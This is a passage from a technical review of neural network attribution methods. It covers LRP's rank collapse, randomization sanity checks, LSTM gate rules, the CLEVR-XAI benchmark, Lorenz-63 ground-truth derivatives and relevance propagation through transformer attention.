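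The exclusions matter for image networks because a convolution with a 1×1 kernel mixes channels but not positions, so the collapse happens separately at each position. Overlapping 3×3 kernels spread the collapse slowly across the image, and dense layers spread it fast because they connect every input to every output.

A real network has finitely many layers, so the theorem describes only a tendency. To see how quickly it appears, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with the dimensions of VGG-16's layers. After seven multiplications, the columns differed only by rounding error.

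The class's share of the map soon becomes too small to see, but the class information is not strictly lost. Because the matrix $M$ is invertible, one could recover the starting class in exact arithmetic after any number of layers.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested the collapse directly by replacing the relevance at an upper layer with random vectors. They propagated pairs of these vectors down the same network and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each layer. A similarity of 1 means that nothing above the starting layer can affect the direction of the map. They used 200 images, with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and two dense layers.

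| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Positive-only rule | Among the fastest to converge; median above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 2, β = 1 | Converged to at least 0.99 |
| Alpha-beta rule, α = 5, β = 4 | Converged less on VGG-16, considerably on ResNet-50 |
| PatternAttribution | Converged more slowly, but still exponentially |
| Basic rule | Did not converge |
| DeepLIFT | Did not converge |
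| DeepLIFT with positive and negative relevance kept apart | Among the fastest to converge |

PatternAttribution estimates from data which part of a neuron's input is signal, and weights relevance accordingly. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad (which blocks weak signals during the backward pass) also reached at least 0.99.

The result for $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ is the most damaging in practice, because LRP's developers had often used and recommended this setting. The theorem doesn't cover this setting because its matrices contain negative entries, but the positive entries evidently outweigh them. Raising $\alpha$ to 5 and $\beta$ to 4 reduces the collapse on VGG-16, but Sixt and colleagues found those heatmaps noisier.

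DeepLIFT avoids this collapse because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other. A negative weight turns negative relevance from the layer above into positive relevance in the layer below. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, the method split into two separate chains of matrices, and both collapsed.

They then compared the heatmaps for the true class and a randomly chosen class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. Methods that had converged scored very close to 1. The others, including the gradient-based ones, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Because this comparison used intact, trained networks, it is the clearest evidence that the positive-only rule discards the information that distinguishes one class from another.

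Such a defect is easy to miss because, as Sixt and colleagues note, the images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet mostly show one kind of object, so a map that marks the object looks right for the predicted class. Removal tests on such images also fail to detect it. In Hooker and colleagues' retraining benchmark, guided backpropagation did about as badly as Integrated Gradients, although only guided backpropagation collapses.

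A map can mark the correct object without depending on the answer it is meant to explain. The developers of the CLEVR-XAI benchmark had suggested that the collapse might matter mainly in networks with very many layers. In response, Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a network to answer questions about computer-generated scenes with 93.47% accuracy. For 1,000 cases, they compared the positive-only map for the correct answer with the maps for a wrong answer of the same type and for a different question.

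Changing the answer being explained left the heatmap visually the same, while changing the question moved the highlights to other objects. Sixt and Landgraf trace this to the architecture, which attaches the question to every pair of image locations. Locations that match the question respond more strongly and so receive more relevance, regardless of which answer is being explained. If someone altered the last layer so that the network output "sphere" instead of "cube", the heatmap would not show the change.

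### Subtracting a second heatmap

Gu and colleagues proposed a repair, contrastive LRP, which subtracts a map for the opposite class. If $R$ is the map for "zebra" and $R_{\text{dual}}$ the map for "not zebra", the result is

$$R_{\text{CLRP}} = \max(0,\; R - R_{\text{dual}}).$$

One version of the contrastive method builds the opposite class by spreading the zebra score evenly over all other classes. The other reverses the signs of the weights leading to the zebra neuron. In both versions, the zebra map and the opposite-class map have the same total relevance, so subtracting one from the other cancels the shared part without rescaling. On photographs with both animals, the contrastive maps highlighted only the target animal.

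Gu and colleagues also tested the methods on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They found the highest-scoring pixel of each map, replaced a 9×9 patch around it with average values, and recorded how much the activation of the true class dropped:

| Method | AlexNet | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random position | 0.077 | 0.081 |
| Gradient | 0.172 | 0.376 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.184 | 0.448 |
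| Positive-only LRP | 0.162 | 0.371 |
| Contrastive, other classes | 0.209 | 0.384 |
| Contrastive, reversed weights | 0.203 | 0.391 |

The positive-only rule did slightly worse than the plain gradient on both networks, reversing the 2015 ranking. Subtraction improved the rule by a quarter or more on AlexNet but by only 4 to 5% on VGG16, where guided backpropagation did best. Guided backpropagation is itself insensitive to class, so this test mainly measures whether a method finds the object. It also uses only one point of each map, so it barely tests how the other points are ranked.

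The subtraction works because the maps still contain a little class information. In the two-neuron example, subtracting map B from map A after five layers leaves 0.03 at the first neuron and zero at the second, which identifies the right neuron with 3% of the original relevance. Sixt and colleagues object that this does not resolve the underlying collapse. The remainder shrinks as the network gets deeper, until only rounding error is left.

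### Randomizing the network

Much of the debate has concerned a different test, which Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, from the last layer downward, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. Randomizing the last layer destroys the network's classifications, so a heatmap that stays the same can't explain them. Guided backpropagation failed this test.

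In the same year, Nie and colleagues explained this failure with a theoretical argument that guided backpropagation tends to reconstruct the input image instead of explaining the decision. This mechanism differs from rank collapse because guided backpropagation applies a rectifier to the backward signal, so its backward pass isn't a product of fixed matrices. Sixt and colleagues ran the randomization test on more methods and found the same division as in their other measurements. On VGG-16, maps from the converging methods kept an SSIM close to 1 even after some convolutional layers had random weights.

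In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) replied in defense of LRP, which several of them had helped develop. They started from a conflict between two tests. In the first, they replaced up to 30 of the highest-scoring image regions with blurred copies, using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on this test, but guided backpropagation and LRP did worse than those three methods on the randomization test.

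Their first objection is that the randomization test rewards noise. SSIM contains the covariance between the two maps, so two maps of unrelated random numbers score close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. The same holds for rank correlation and squared error after normalization. Gradients in deep rectifier networks vary almost like noise, which may partly explain their good scores.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful heatmap shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomized. Suppose the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower part with its trained weights and $g$ is the upper part with random ones. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to a pixel, $g$ can't either, so the pixel should get zero relevance before and after randomization. Residual connections preserve even more, since activations can bypass a randomized layer. When they randomized a single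 layer in a ResNet-34, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones.

Large activations also tend to stay influential when the weights are random. Suppose a neuron has two equally large groups of inputs, and every activation in the first group is ten times as large as any in the second. If the weights are random with mean zero and the first group's total contribution is positive, their formula gives at most a 3% chance that the second group's total is larger. Regions with strong activations therefore probably dominate the output both before and after randomization.

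Binder and colleagues conclude that a randomization test can show whether the upper layers have any effect on a heatmap, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass it. They accept Adebayo and colleagues' premise that changing the weights should change the explanation. They also admit that their own test has faults, since it uses altered images and its results depend on the kind of alteration.

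This is a good argument against treating a low SSIM as a sign of quality, but it doesn't justify the positive-only rule. The cosine measurements replace the relevance without changing the network, and the comparison between classes uses a fully trained network. The noise objection might explain why gradient maps for two classes differ as much as they do, but not why positive-only maps for two classes are nearly the same. Some pixels matter for no class, but those showing a zebra or an elephant surely matter for at least one.

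Later work has complicated both accounts. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, attribute the insensitivity of guided backpropagation, RectGrad and the positive-only rule to their removal of negative terms. An active rectifier's weight vector makes an acute angle with the input. The gradient sums these vectors with positive and negative coefficients, so the terms largely cancel. Without the negative terms, the sum points roughly toward the input. Zheng, Sang and Xu prove that the map approximates the input image for a network with one wide hidden layer of suitably random weights.

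As Zheng and colleagues applied a filtering rule to more layers of VGG16, the maps resembled the input more closely, and the resemblance was stronger with random weights than with trained ones. This would explain why randomizing the upper layers leaves the map intact. When they instead deleted most of the upper layers' weights, for instance keeping only 0.25% of the inputs to a dense layer, the maps lost much of their content.

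Zheng and colleagues treat this result as evidence against rank collapse, since a fully collapsed map should stay the same whatever changes in the higher layers. But the theorem excludes columns that are zero or at right angles to each other, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to create such columns. The evidence against Binder and colleagues' account seems stronger. When Zheng and colleagues started the backward pass from only the largest 10% of activations in an upper layer, or only the smallest 10% of the nonzero ones, the resulting maps hardly differed, so the effect does not require large activations.

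They suggest reading these maps as a picture of the input information the network uses, rather than as scores for pixels. For example, the maps of a trained VGG16 keep the outline of a bird and lose the leaves behind it. This reading is compatible with class insensitivity, because several classes can use the same information. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed failure on sanity checks as the typical weakness of backpropagation with modified rules, with guided backpropagation as their example.

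### Different rules at different depths

LRP users now often avoid the positive-only rule near the output. Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2019) used the basic rule in the dense layers and the alpha-beta rule, with $\alpha$ set to 1 or 2, in the convolutional layers. In a 2019 overview, Montavon and colleagues recommended combining the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. Binder and colleagues also combined rules in their demonstration on VGG-16, using the basic rule in the dense layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, where $\gamma$ fell from 1.0 to 0.01.

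Composites restore some sensitivity to class. Sixt and colleagues randomized the upper layers of VGG-16 and found that the maps from Kohlbrenner and colleagues' composite changed. The relevance vectors stayed distinct through the dense layers but began to converge at the first layer that used the alpha-beta rule.

To see what survives, suppose that the last convolutional layer has two locations, each of which feeds two pixels, and that the layers below have collapsed to a fixed split of 0.6 and 0.4 within each location. If the basic rule sends 90% of class A's relevance to the first location and 90% of class B's to the second, the maps are

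$$\text{A: } (0.54,\ 0.36,\ 0.06,\ 0.04), \qquad \text{B: } (0.06,\ 0.04,\ 0.54,\ 0.36).$$

The maps show which location matters for which class, but the pattern within each location is the same for every class. Sixt and Landgraf describe this for a final layer of 8×8 locations, where the class can only rescale the map on an 8×8 grid. The rest of a sharp-looking heatmap comes from the lower layers. Such maps may be enough to tell a zebra from an elephant standing next to it, but not to show which markings distinguish two similar species.

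On ResNet-50, the composite didn't prevent the collapse even at this coarse level. That network averages over all locations just before its output, so every location of the last convolutional layer gets the same gradient. The later convolutions work on a grid of only 7×7, where a few 3×3 kernels cover almost all of it. The developers had noticed a related effect earlier. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon, Samek and Müller advised using few fully connected layers so that relevance stays connected to the predicted concept.

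Sixt and colleagues did not test the gamma rule, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem doesn't apply to $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ either, but that setting still collapsed. The gamma rule should keep most of the class information when $\gamma$ is small and lose more as $\gamma$ grows.

### The theory behind the positive-only rule

LRP's advocates often cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust the method. Sixt and Landgraf object that the theory hardly restricts the choice of the root point, where a neuron's relevance is zero. One finds a root by moving from the input $x$ in some direction $v$ until the neuron switches off, and the inputs then receive

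$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ij} v_i}{\sum_h w_{hj} v_h} R_j.$$

A neuron with inputs (4, 1, 1), weights (1, 1, −3) and a relevance of 2 has contributions of +4, +1 and −3, the same as in the first section's example.

| Direction $v$ | Root point | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs (basic rule) | (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| Only inputs with positive weights (positive-only rule) | (2.4, 0.6, 1) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
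| The weights (nearest root) | (3.82, 0.82, 1.55) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.64 |

At all three root points, the neuron's relevance is zero and the inputs are non-negative, as they would be after a rectifier. Yet the third input, which lowers the output, gets −3, 0 or most of the relevance, depending on which point is used. Montavon and others originally chose between the rules by the range of values the inputs can take, but that criterion doesn't determine which of these points to use.

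Depth adds another problem. In a rectifier network, a first-order expansion is exact only within the linear region around the input, the set of nearby points where the gradient stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding layer by layer can't enlarge this region, although the search for more convenient root points was one of the motives for doing so. They then distinguish two cases. If the root points stay fixed as the input varies slightly, the decomposition reduces to

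$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x}),$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the root point at the input layer and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. With a root at zero and no relevance there, this is gradient times input. If the root points move with the input, as they do under the positive-only rule, their derivatives enter the calculation at every layer, and a suitable choice can produce any heatmap at all. Sixt and Landgraf write that "a theory under which anything can be justified is clearly insufficient."

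The usual derivation for deep networks avoids those derivatives by assuming that a neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant. That factor depends on the layers above, so it is constant at best within one linear region. Gu and colleagues had already objected to a stricter version of the assumption, in which relevance equals activation, because this holds only at the last layer. They also showed that, under the assumption, including all the higher-order terms gives the same rules, so a better approximation wouldn't remove the class insensitivity.

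Sixt and Landgraf checked the root points for 1,000 random inputs to a network with three layers of ten neurons. Every rule they tried placed some root points outside the input's linear region, and some of these points gave exactly the same output as the input, so they explain nothing about that output. These counterexamples refute a general guarantee, as they argue, but the network was small and untrained, so the test doesn't show how often these failures occur in trained networks.

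The critique removes a justification but does not show that every LRP heatmap is wrong. Two of the original guarantees also still hold. Montavon and colleagues showed in 2015 that if every local step conserves relevance and produces no negative scores, the whole heatmap has both properties too. The positive-only rule meets these conditions whether or not its root points are valid. However, banning negative scores also makes the rule's matrices non-negative, which drives their product toward rank one.

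## Tasks whose relevant inputs are known in advance

The designer of a task can decide in advance which inputs determine the right answer. If a network learns the task, its heatmaps should mark those inputs. Researchers can check this on intact inputs, which avoids the side effects of removing pixels or words. However, the check is valid only if the network solves the task the way its designer intended.

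### Splitting relevance between a gate and a signal

Some of the first tests of this kind compared propagation rules for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) keeps running values in memory cells. At step $t$, a cell's content is

$$c_t = i_t z_t + f_t c_{t-1}.$$

Here $z_t$ is the new signal. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the signal enters the cell, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. Another gate scales the cell's output. Each gate is the sigmoid of a weighted sum of the current input and the cells' previous outputs, so the gates also depend on the data.

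A gate times a signal, like a renormalized activation, has no separate terms among which to share relevance. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, and Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, compared four ways to split the relevance of the product. Suppose the gate is 0.5, the signal is −0.4, and their product, −0.2, has a relevance of −0.2:

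| Rule | Gate | Signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Half each | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| In proportion to value | −1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| In proportion to absolute value | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.2 |
| Gradient times input | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The proportional rule divides by the gate plus the signal, a sum the network never computes. Here the two nearly cancel, so the relevance shares become very large. Gradient times input doubles the total relevance, as it does for any product of two inputs.

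Giving everything to the signal amounts to holding the gate constant. The original argument for this rule was that gates control the flow of information but are not information themselves. Arras and colleagues add a justification from deep Taylor decomposition. They model the product's relevance as

$$R(z_g, z_s) = c\,\sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s),$$

where $z_g$ and $z_s$ are the pre-activations of the gate and the signal and $c$ is a constant. A sigmoid is never zero, so the relevance can vanish only at $z_s = 0$. The gate's first-order term contains the factor $\tanh(z_s)$, which is zero at that point, so the gate receives nothing.

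This holds at every root point, so the freedom to choose roots, which Sixt and Landgraf criticized, does not affect this result. But it also means that the derivation would assign the gate no relevance, however much information the gate carried. The signal's term is also inexact. At $z_s = 2$, the expansion gives the signal about twice the available relevance because the hyperbolic tangent has flattened out. The rule instead passes on exactly the relevance the product received.

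Combined with the basic rule for the sum in the memory cell, this rule gives the signal from $T$ steps back a share proportional to

$$i_{t-T}\, z_{t-T} \prod_{k=0}^{T-1} f_{t-k}.$$

With forget gates of 0.9, a signal from 20 steps back keeps 12% of its weight. Arras and colleagues treat this decay as a problem and propose networks whose forget gate is always 1. But the decay seems correct for an ordinary LSTM, because the cell forgets at the same rate in the forward pass.

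### Adding and subtracting two numbers

To test the four rules, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers from a sequence. Every position holds a pair of values. At most positions, the first value is a random number and the second is zero. At two random positions, $a$ and $b$, the numbers $n_a$ and $n_b$ are in the second slot instead. The network has to output $n_a + n_b$ or $n_a - n_b$ and ignore everything else.

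The numbers were between 0.5 and 1, and for addition they could also be negative. The training sequences had 4 to 10 positions, and the test sequences had 13 or 14. A network with one memory cell and a linear output is enough for either task and has 17 trainable parameters. The researchers trained 50 such networks per task, all with a mean squared error below 0.0001.

They then computed one relevance score per position and checked two things. One was the correlation between the scores at $a$ and $b$ and the numbers there, which for subtraction should be 1 for the first number and −1 for the second. The other was the share of all relevance, in absolute size, that fell on the two positions. The table gives averages over the 50 networks, in percent:

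| Method | Addition: correlations | Addition: share | Subtraction: correlations | Subtraction: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, all to the signal | 100.0 / 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.5 / −99.3 | 99.3 |
| LRP, half each | 29.0 / 51.5 | 54.1 | 7.7 / −28.9 | 42.3 |
| LRP, proportional | 0.8 / 10.1 | 18.1 | 3.1 / −8.4 | 15.0 |
| LRP, proportional to absolute value | 7.0 / 12.4 | 18.0 | 1.2 / −23.0 | 15.1 |
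| Gradient times input | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.7 | 97.9 / −98.8 | 98.3 |
| Leave-one-out | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.0 / −69.0 | 25.4 |

The choice of gate rule has a very large effect. Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 positions would put about 15% on the two that matter, and both proportional rules do no better than that on subtraction. All the LRP variants in the table conserve relevance at the product, so conservation is again a poor indicator of quality.

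Gradient times input does practically as well as the best LRP rule, as expected given that the correct output is a linear function of the two numbers. The task can therefore expose a bad gate rule, but it can hardly show that a good one improves on linear attribution. The methods differ visibly only in how closely the scores at $a$ and $b$ sum to the output. For addition, the mean squared gap between that sum and the output was 0.000002 with the best LRP rule and 0.0024 with gradient times input. For subtraction, the gaps were about equal.

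Arras and colleagues left sensitivity analysis out of the table because it performed poorly. If a network adds by summing the second slot over all positions, its derivative with respect to that slot is 1 everywhere, even where the slot is empty. The derivative therefore can't show which slots are filled or what they contain.

The leave-one-out score fails on subtraction, although it directly measures what the network does when a number is missing. Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks handle a missing number poorly because every training input contained two relevant numbers. If so, the scores accurately describe the network's behavior but don't match the designer's answer.

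A separate experiment suggests that the tie with gradient times input doesn't hold for less linear problems. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from film reviews that an LSTM had classified correctly, and measured how much accuracy fell on a scale where random removal scores 0 and the leave-one-out ranking scores 100. LRP that gives all relevance to the signal scored 97, gradient times input 66, sensitivity analysis 35 and the proportional rule 15. The gap is large, although the usual doubts about removal tests apply.

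*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) also includes a test with a known answer, using real language. It takes networks that predict whether a verb should be singular or plural and checks whether the highest-scoring word is the verb's subject. According to Arras and colleagues, LRP and DeepLIFT did best, both using a rule that assigns all relevance to the signal.

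### When the gate carries the information

The signal-takes-all rule works as long as the network stores its information in the signals. Arras and colleagues report that the rule did worse on the arithmetic tasks when they gave the LSTM more memory cells. They think the gates may then also store the numbers. Nothing in training prevents this, since the network only has to output the right result.

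The failure is easier to see in another of their examples, a small game in which an agent moves left or right along a line and collects coins. Coins count only after the agent has picked up a money bag, and the reward comes at the end. The researchers trained an LSTM to predict this reward from the whole sequence of moves, then used LRP to find the events that led to it. The network had input gates but no forget or output gates.

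When all relevance went to the signal, the coins received some but the money bag received none. The network had stored the bag's pickup and used it to open the input gate of a coin counter, so the bag acted through the gate. The half and proportional rules, which had failed at arithmetic, both assigned relevance to the bag and the moves that led to it. A little relevance stayed in the network instead of reaching the inputs.

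This evidence consists of a couple of example sequences, and the signal in this network was a sigmoid, for which the deep Taylor argument doesn't support the signal-takes-all rule. Still, it shows that no fixed split is right for every network. Which rule keeps the relevant information depends on whether the network uses its gates only to control the signal or to store facts, and a user who wants an explanation usually doesn't know that beforehand. The same difficulty applies to the products in a transformer's attention layers.

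### Questions about rendered scenes

To build image tests with a known answer, researchers need to control what is in the picture. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek use computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a gray surface. The objects differ in shape, color, size and material, and often overlap. The network gets an image and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The program that generates the question also identifies the object in question, so the researchers know exactly which pixels belong to that object.

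The collection has 10,000 images, 39,761 simple questions about a single object, and 100,000 complex questions that involve counting, comparing or spatial relations. The researchers trained a Relation Network on separate data. The network processes the image with four convolutional layers and the question with an LSTM, then combines the results in several dense layers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

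They score a heatmap in two ways. Let $G$ be the set of target pixels and $R_p$ the relevance of pixel $p$, which must not be negative. Mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that lies on the target:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} R_p}{\sum_p R_p}.$$

Rank accuracy takes as many top-scoring pixels as the target has pixels, and gives the share of them that lie on the target:

$$\text{rank} = \frac{|P_{\text{top}} \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad |P_{\text{top}}| = |G|.$$

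For example, suppose the target has four pixels with scores of 5, 1, 1 and 1, one background pixel has a score of 8, and the rest have zero. The target has 8 of the 16 points of total relevance, so mass accuracy is 0.5. The top four pixels include the background pixel and three from the target, so rank accuracy is 0.75. A few extreme scores outside the target lower mass accuracy much more than rank accuracy.

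These are the average scores on correctly answered simple questions. The last column counts relevance on any object, not just the target:

| Method | Mass | Rank | Mass, any object |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive-only with a special input rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| LRP, positive-only in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
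| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Grad-CAM weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their average gradients, which gives a coarse heatmap. The methods ranked in largely the same order on complex questions. For the strictest version of the target on these questions, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82 and gradient times input had 0.39.

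A nonlinear rule appears to clearly outperform linear attribution here, and its treatment of signs seems to be the reason. The LRP variant closest to gradient times input, which uses the epsilon rule in every layer, did very poorly. Using the epsilon rule instead of the positive-only rule in just the last three layers made little difference.

But the highest-scoring rule is the same positive-only rule that loses information about classes. The benchmark can't detect that loss, because the target object stays the same whichever answer is being explained. In Sixt and Landgraf's test on a similar network, the map changed with the question but not with the answer. So the high scores show that the rule keeps useful information about which object the question selected, but not that it explains the answer.

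### Pooling, baselines and object size

Every method except Grad-CAM gives a separate score to each of a pixel's three color channels, but the two measures use a single non-negative number per pixel. Arras, Osman and Samek tried ten ways to combine the channels and reported the best one for each method and each measure. For mass accuracy, the best was usually the sum of the squared scores, with or without first setting negative scores to zero. For rank accuracy, it was the largest absolute value among the channel scores.

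Squaring can change mass accuracy substantially without changing the pixel ranking. If each of 10 target pixels has a score of 3 and each of 90 background pixels has a score of 1, the mass accuracy is 30/120, or 0.25. After squaring, it is 90/180, or 0.5. The values in the mass column are therefore useful for comparing methods but mean little by themselves. Summing the squared channel scores also discards their signs, so evidence for and against the answer counts alike. For example, a pixel with channel scores of 2, −2 and 0 has a sum of zero but a squared sum of 8. This removes much of the difference between the epsilon rule and the positive-only rule before they are compared.

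Arras, Osman and Samek acknowledge that they also chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself. Some methods gained much more from this than others. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 with the average color as its reference image but only 0.27 with a black one. Gradient times input implicitly uses a black reference because the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, and the researchers never adjusted it. They expect that centering the pixel values would have improved its score, because the gray background would then be close to zero. The table therefore probably understates how well linear attribution performs.

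Object size also matters. Keeping only questions whose target covered at least 1,000 pixels raised mass accuracy from 0.43 to 0.77 for gradient times input and from 0.85 to 0.91 for LRP. Much of the gap on this measure therefore comes from small or partly hidden objects. The gap in rank accuracy shrank less, with gradient times input at 0.52 and LRP at 0.73.

The main uncertainty is whether the network uses only the target. In a check with questions about color, which can be answered only from the object itself, the scores of the best methods rose by at most 0.02. However, the target mask leaves out shadows, which the network could use to judge shape. It also leaves out the other objects, which the network may have to rule out to find, for example, the only tiny cyan sphere. Integrated Gradients places 97% of its relevance on objects but only 71% on the target, so about a quarter goes to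 other objects. For LRP the figure is about a tenth. Relevance on other objects counts as an error in the benchmark, but it might partly be a correct description of how the network found the target.

### A system with known derivatives

The arithmetic and image tasks both ask for relevance, so sensitivity analysis starts at a disadvantage. A fairer test has a separate correct answer for each question. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues construct such answers for the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of convection that became the standard example of chaos:

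$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3} z.$$

The state circles around one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. Small disturbances have little effect inside a lobe, but in the crossing region, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, they can determine which lobe the state circles next.

The researchers trained a rectifier network with three hidden layers to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead. It explained 99.99% of the variance on test data. From the equations alone, they also calculated how each variable of the true future state depends on each variable of the current state. This gives nine exact derivatives per point. They turned these derivatives into three references, one for each question that an explanation might answer:

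| Question | Reference | Methods that match it |
|---|---|---|
| How would the forecast change if this input changed slightly? | The derivative | Gradient |
| How much does the input's present value add to the forecast? | Derivative times value | Gradient times input, LRP |
| How much does the input account for the difference from a chosen baseline? | Derivative averaged along a path, times the difference | Integrated Gradients, Shapley values |

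At 500 points, each kind of method agreed best with its own reference. For all methods except the positive-only rule, the absolute scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference and at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. With signs included, the gradient had almost no correlation with gradient times input or LRP (−0.08 to 0.02).

The first Lorenz equation shows why sensitivity and relevance differ. The derivative of $dx/dt$ with respect to $y$ is always 10, but the term that $y$ adds is $10y$, which is 100 at $y = 10 and only 1 at $y = 0.1$. In the crossing region, the network's gradient therefore marks $x$ and $y$ as important, while gradient times input assigns them little relevance. Sensitivity analysis is the right tool for a forecaster who wants to know where a measurement error would do the most damage. Relevance would direct that forecaster's attention away from the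 most unstable part of the system. It correctly measures what the inputs' present values contribute relative to the average state, which is zero in the network's standardized inputs.

Among the LRP variants, the epsilon and gamma rules had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient times input, as expected on a rectifier network. The positive-only rule had a correlation of 0.68, although the version Higgs and colleagues describe used it in only one layer and the epsilon rule in the others. They advise against such rules when the output is a signed quantity, because opposing influences are often part of the explanation in weather and climate. The CLEVR-XAI ranking was the reverse, but the correct answer there was a location, so dropping the negative evidence did no harm.

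The agreement with the references is weaker evidence than it seems, because each reference applies a method's own formula to the true derivatives. The reference for relevance is defined as gradient times input, so an LRP rule that departs from gradient times input will usually agree with the reference less, even if it departs for a good reason. Higgs and colleagues therefore treat each reference as ground truth only for the methods it matches.

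Their design does reveal a difference between the network and the system it imitates. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference was best where the system stretches disturbances much more in one direction than in another, mostly in the crossing region. The forecasts were somewhat worse there. Inside the lobes, where the network predicted best, the explanations agreed least with the physics. The gradient explanation can't be at fault for this, because backpropagation computes the network's own derivatives exactly. The network must have learned derivatives that differ from the true ones and still predicted well, which is possible in the lobes because errors hardly grow there.

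Higgs and colleagues call Lorenz-63 a best case, with three inputs and fully known equations. Real weather models have huge numbers of correlated inputs, and the derivatives available for comparison come from physical models that are approximations. Even so, they cite a 2026 comparison of this kind for GraphCast, a neural network for global weather forecasts. Its derivatives were numerically exact, but the effect of moisture was ten times too large compared with a conventional weather model.

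## Attention in transformers: held constant or propagated through

A transformer multiplies attention weights by values much as an LSTM multiplies gates by signals, and researchers again disagree about how to split the relevance of the product. One method holds the attention weights constant, so all the relevance goes to the values. The other gives half the relevance to the weights and propagates that half further back. Both beat gradient times input on most tests, but the evidence doesn't show that either is generally better than the other.

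### Why gradient times input breaks conservation

A transformer represents each token of a text by a vector. From each of these vectors, an attention head computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using learned linear maps. To update position $j$, it compares that position's query with every key, turns the resulting scores into weights with a softmax, and adds up the weighted values:

$$u_{ij} = \frac{q_j \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{u_{ij}}}{\sum_h e^{u_{hj}}}, \qquad y_j = \sum_i a_{ij} v_i,$$

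where $d$ is the length of the key vectors.

Gradient-times-input scores sum to the rate at which the output would grow if all the inputs were scaled up together. This sum equals the output only if the output grows in proportion to the inputs, as in a ReLU network without biases. Ali, Schnake and colleagues showed in *XAI for Transformers* that attention heads and layer normalization both break this proportionality.

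In an attention head, scaling the tokens by a factor $t$ multiplies the values by $t$ but the scores by $t^2$, because the query and the key both grow. For each component of the output, the total is

$$y_j + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_j(u, v).$$

The covariance measures whether positions with high scores also have high values, with each position weighted by its attention. It is unlikely to be zero because the scores and values come from the same tokens. The explanation therefore gives some heads too much weight and others too little.

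Layer normalization has the opposite problem: its output barely responds to scaling, so almost no relevance gets through. The fraction that does is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$, this is one millionth. The individual scores can still be large, but the positive and negative ones cancel.

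### Holding attention constant

Ali and colleagues' remedy is to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as fixed numbers during the backward pass. The head then acts as a linear layer, and the basic rule applies:

$$R(v_i) = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij} v_i}{\sum_h a_{hj} v_h} R(y_j).$$

The queries and keys get no relevance. In layer normalization, the fixed denominator cancels and only the subtraction of the mean remains:

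$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/N)}{\sum_h x_h\,(\delta_{hj} - 1/N)} R(y_j),$$

where $N$ is the number of activations in the mean and $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise.

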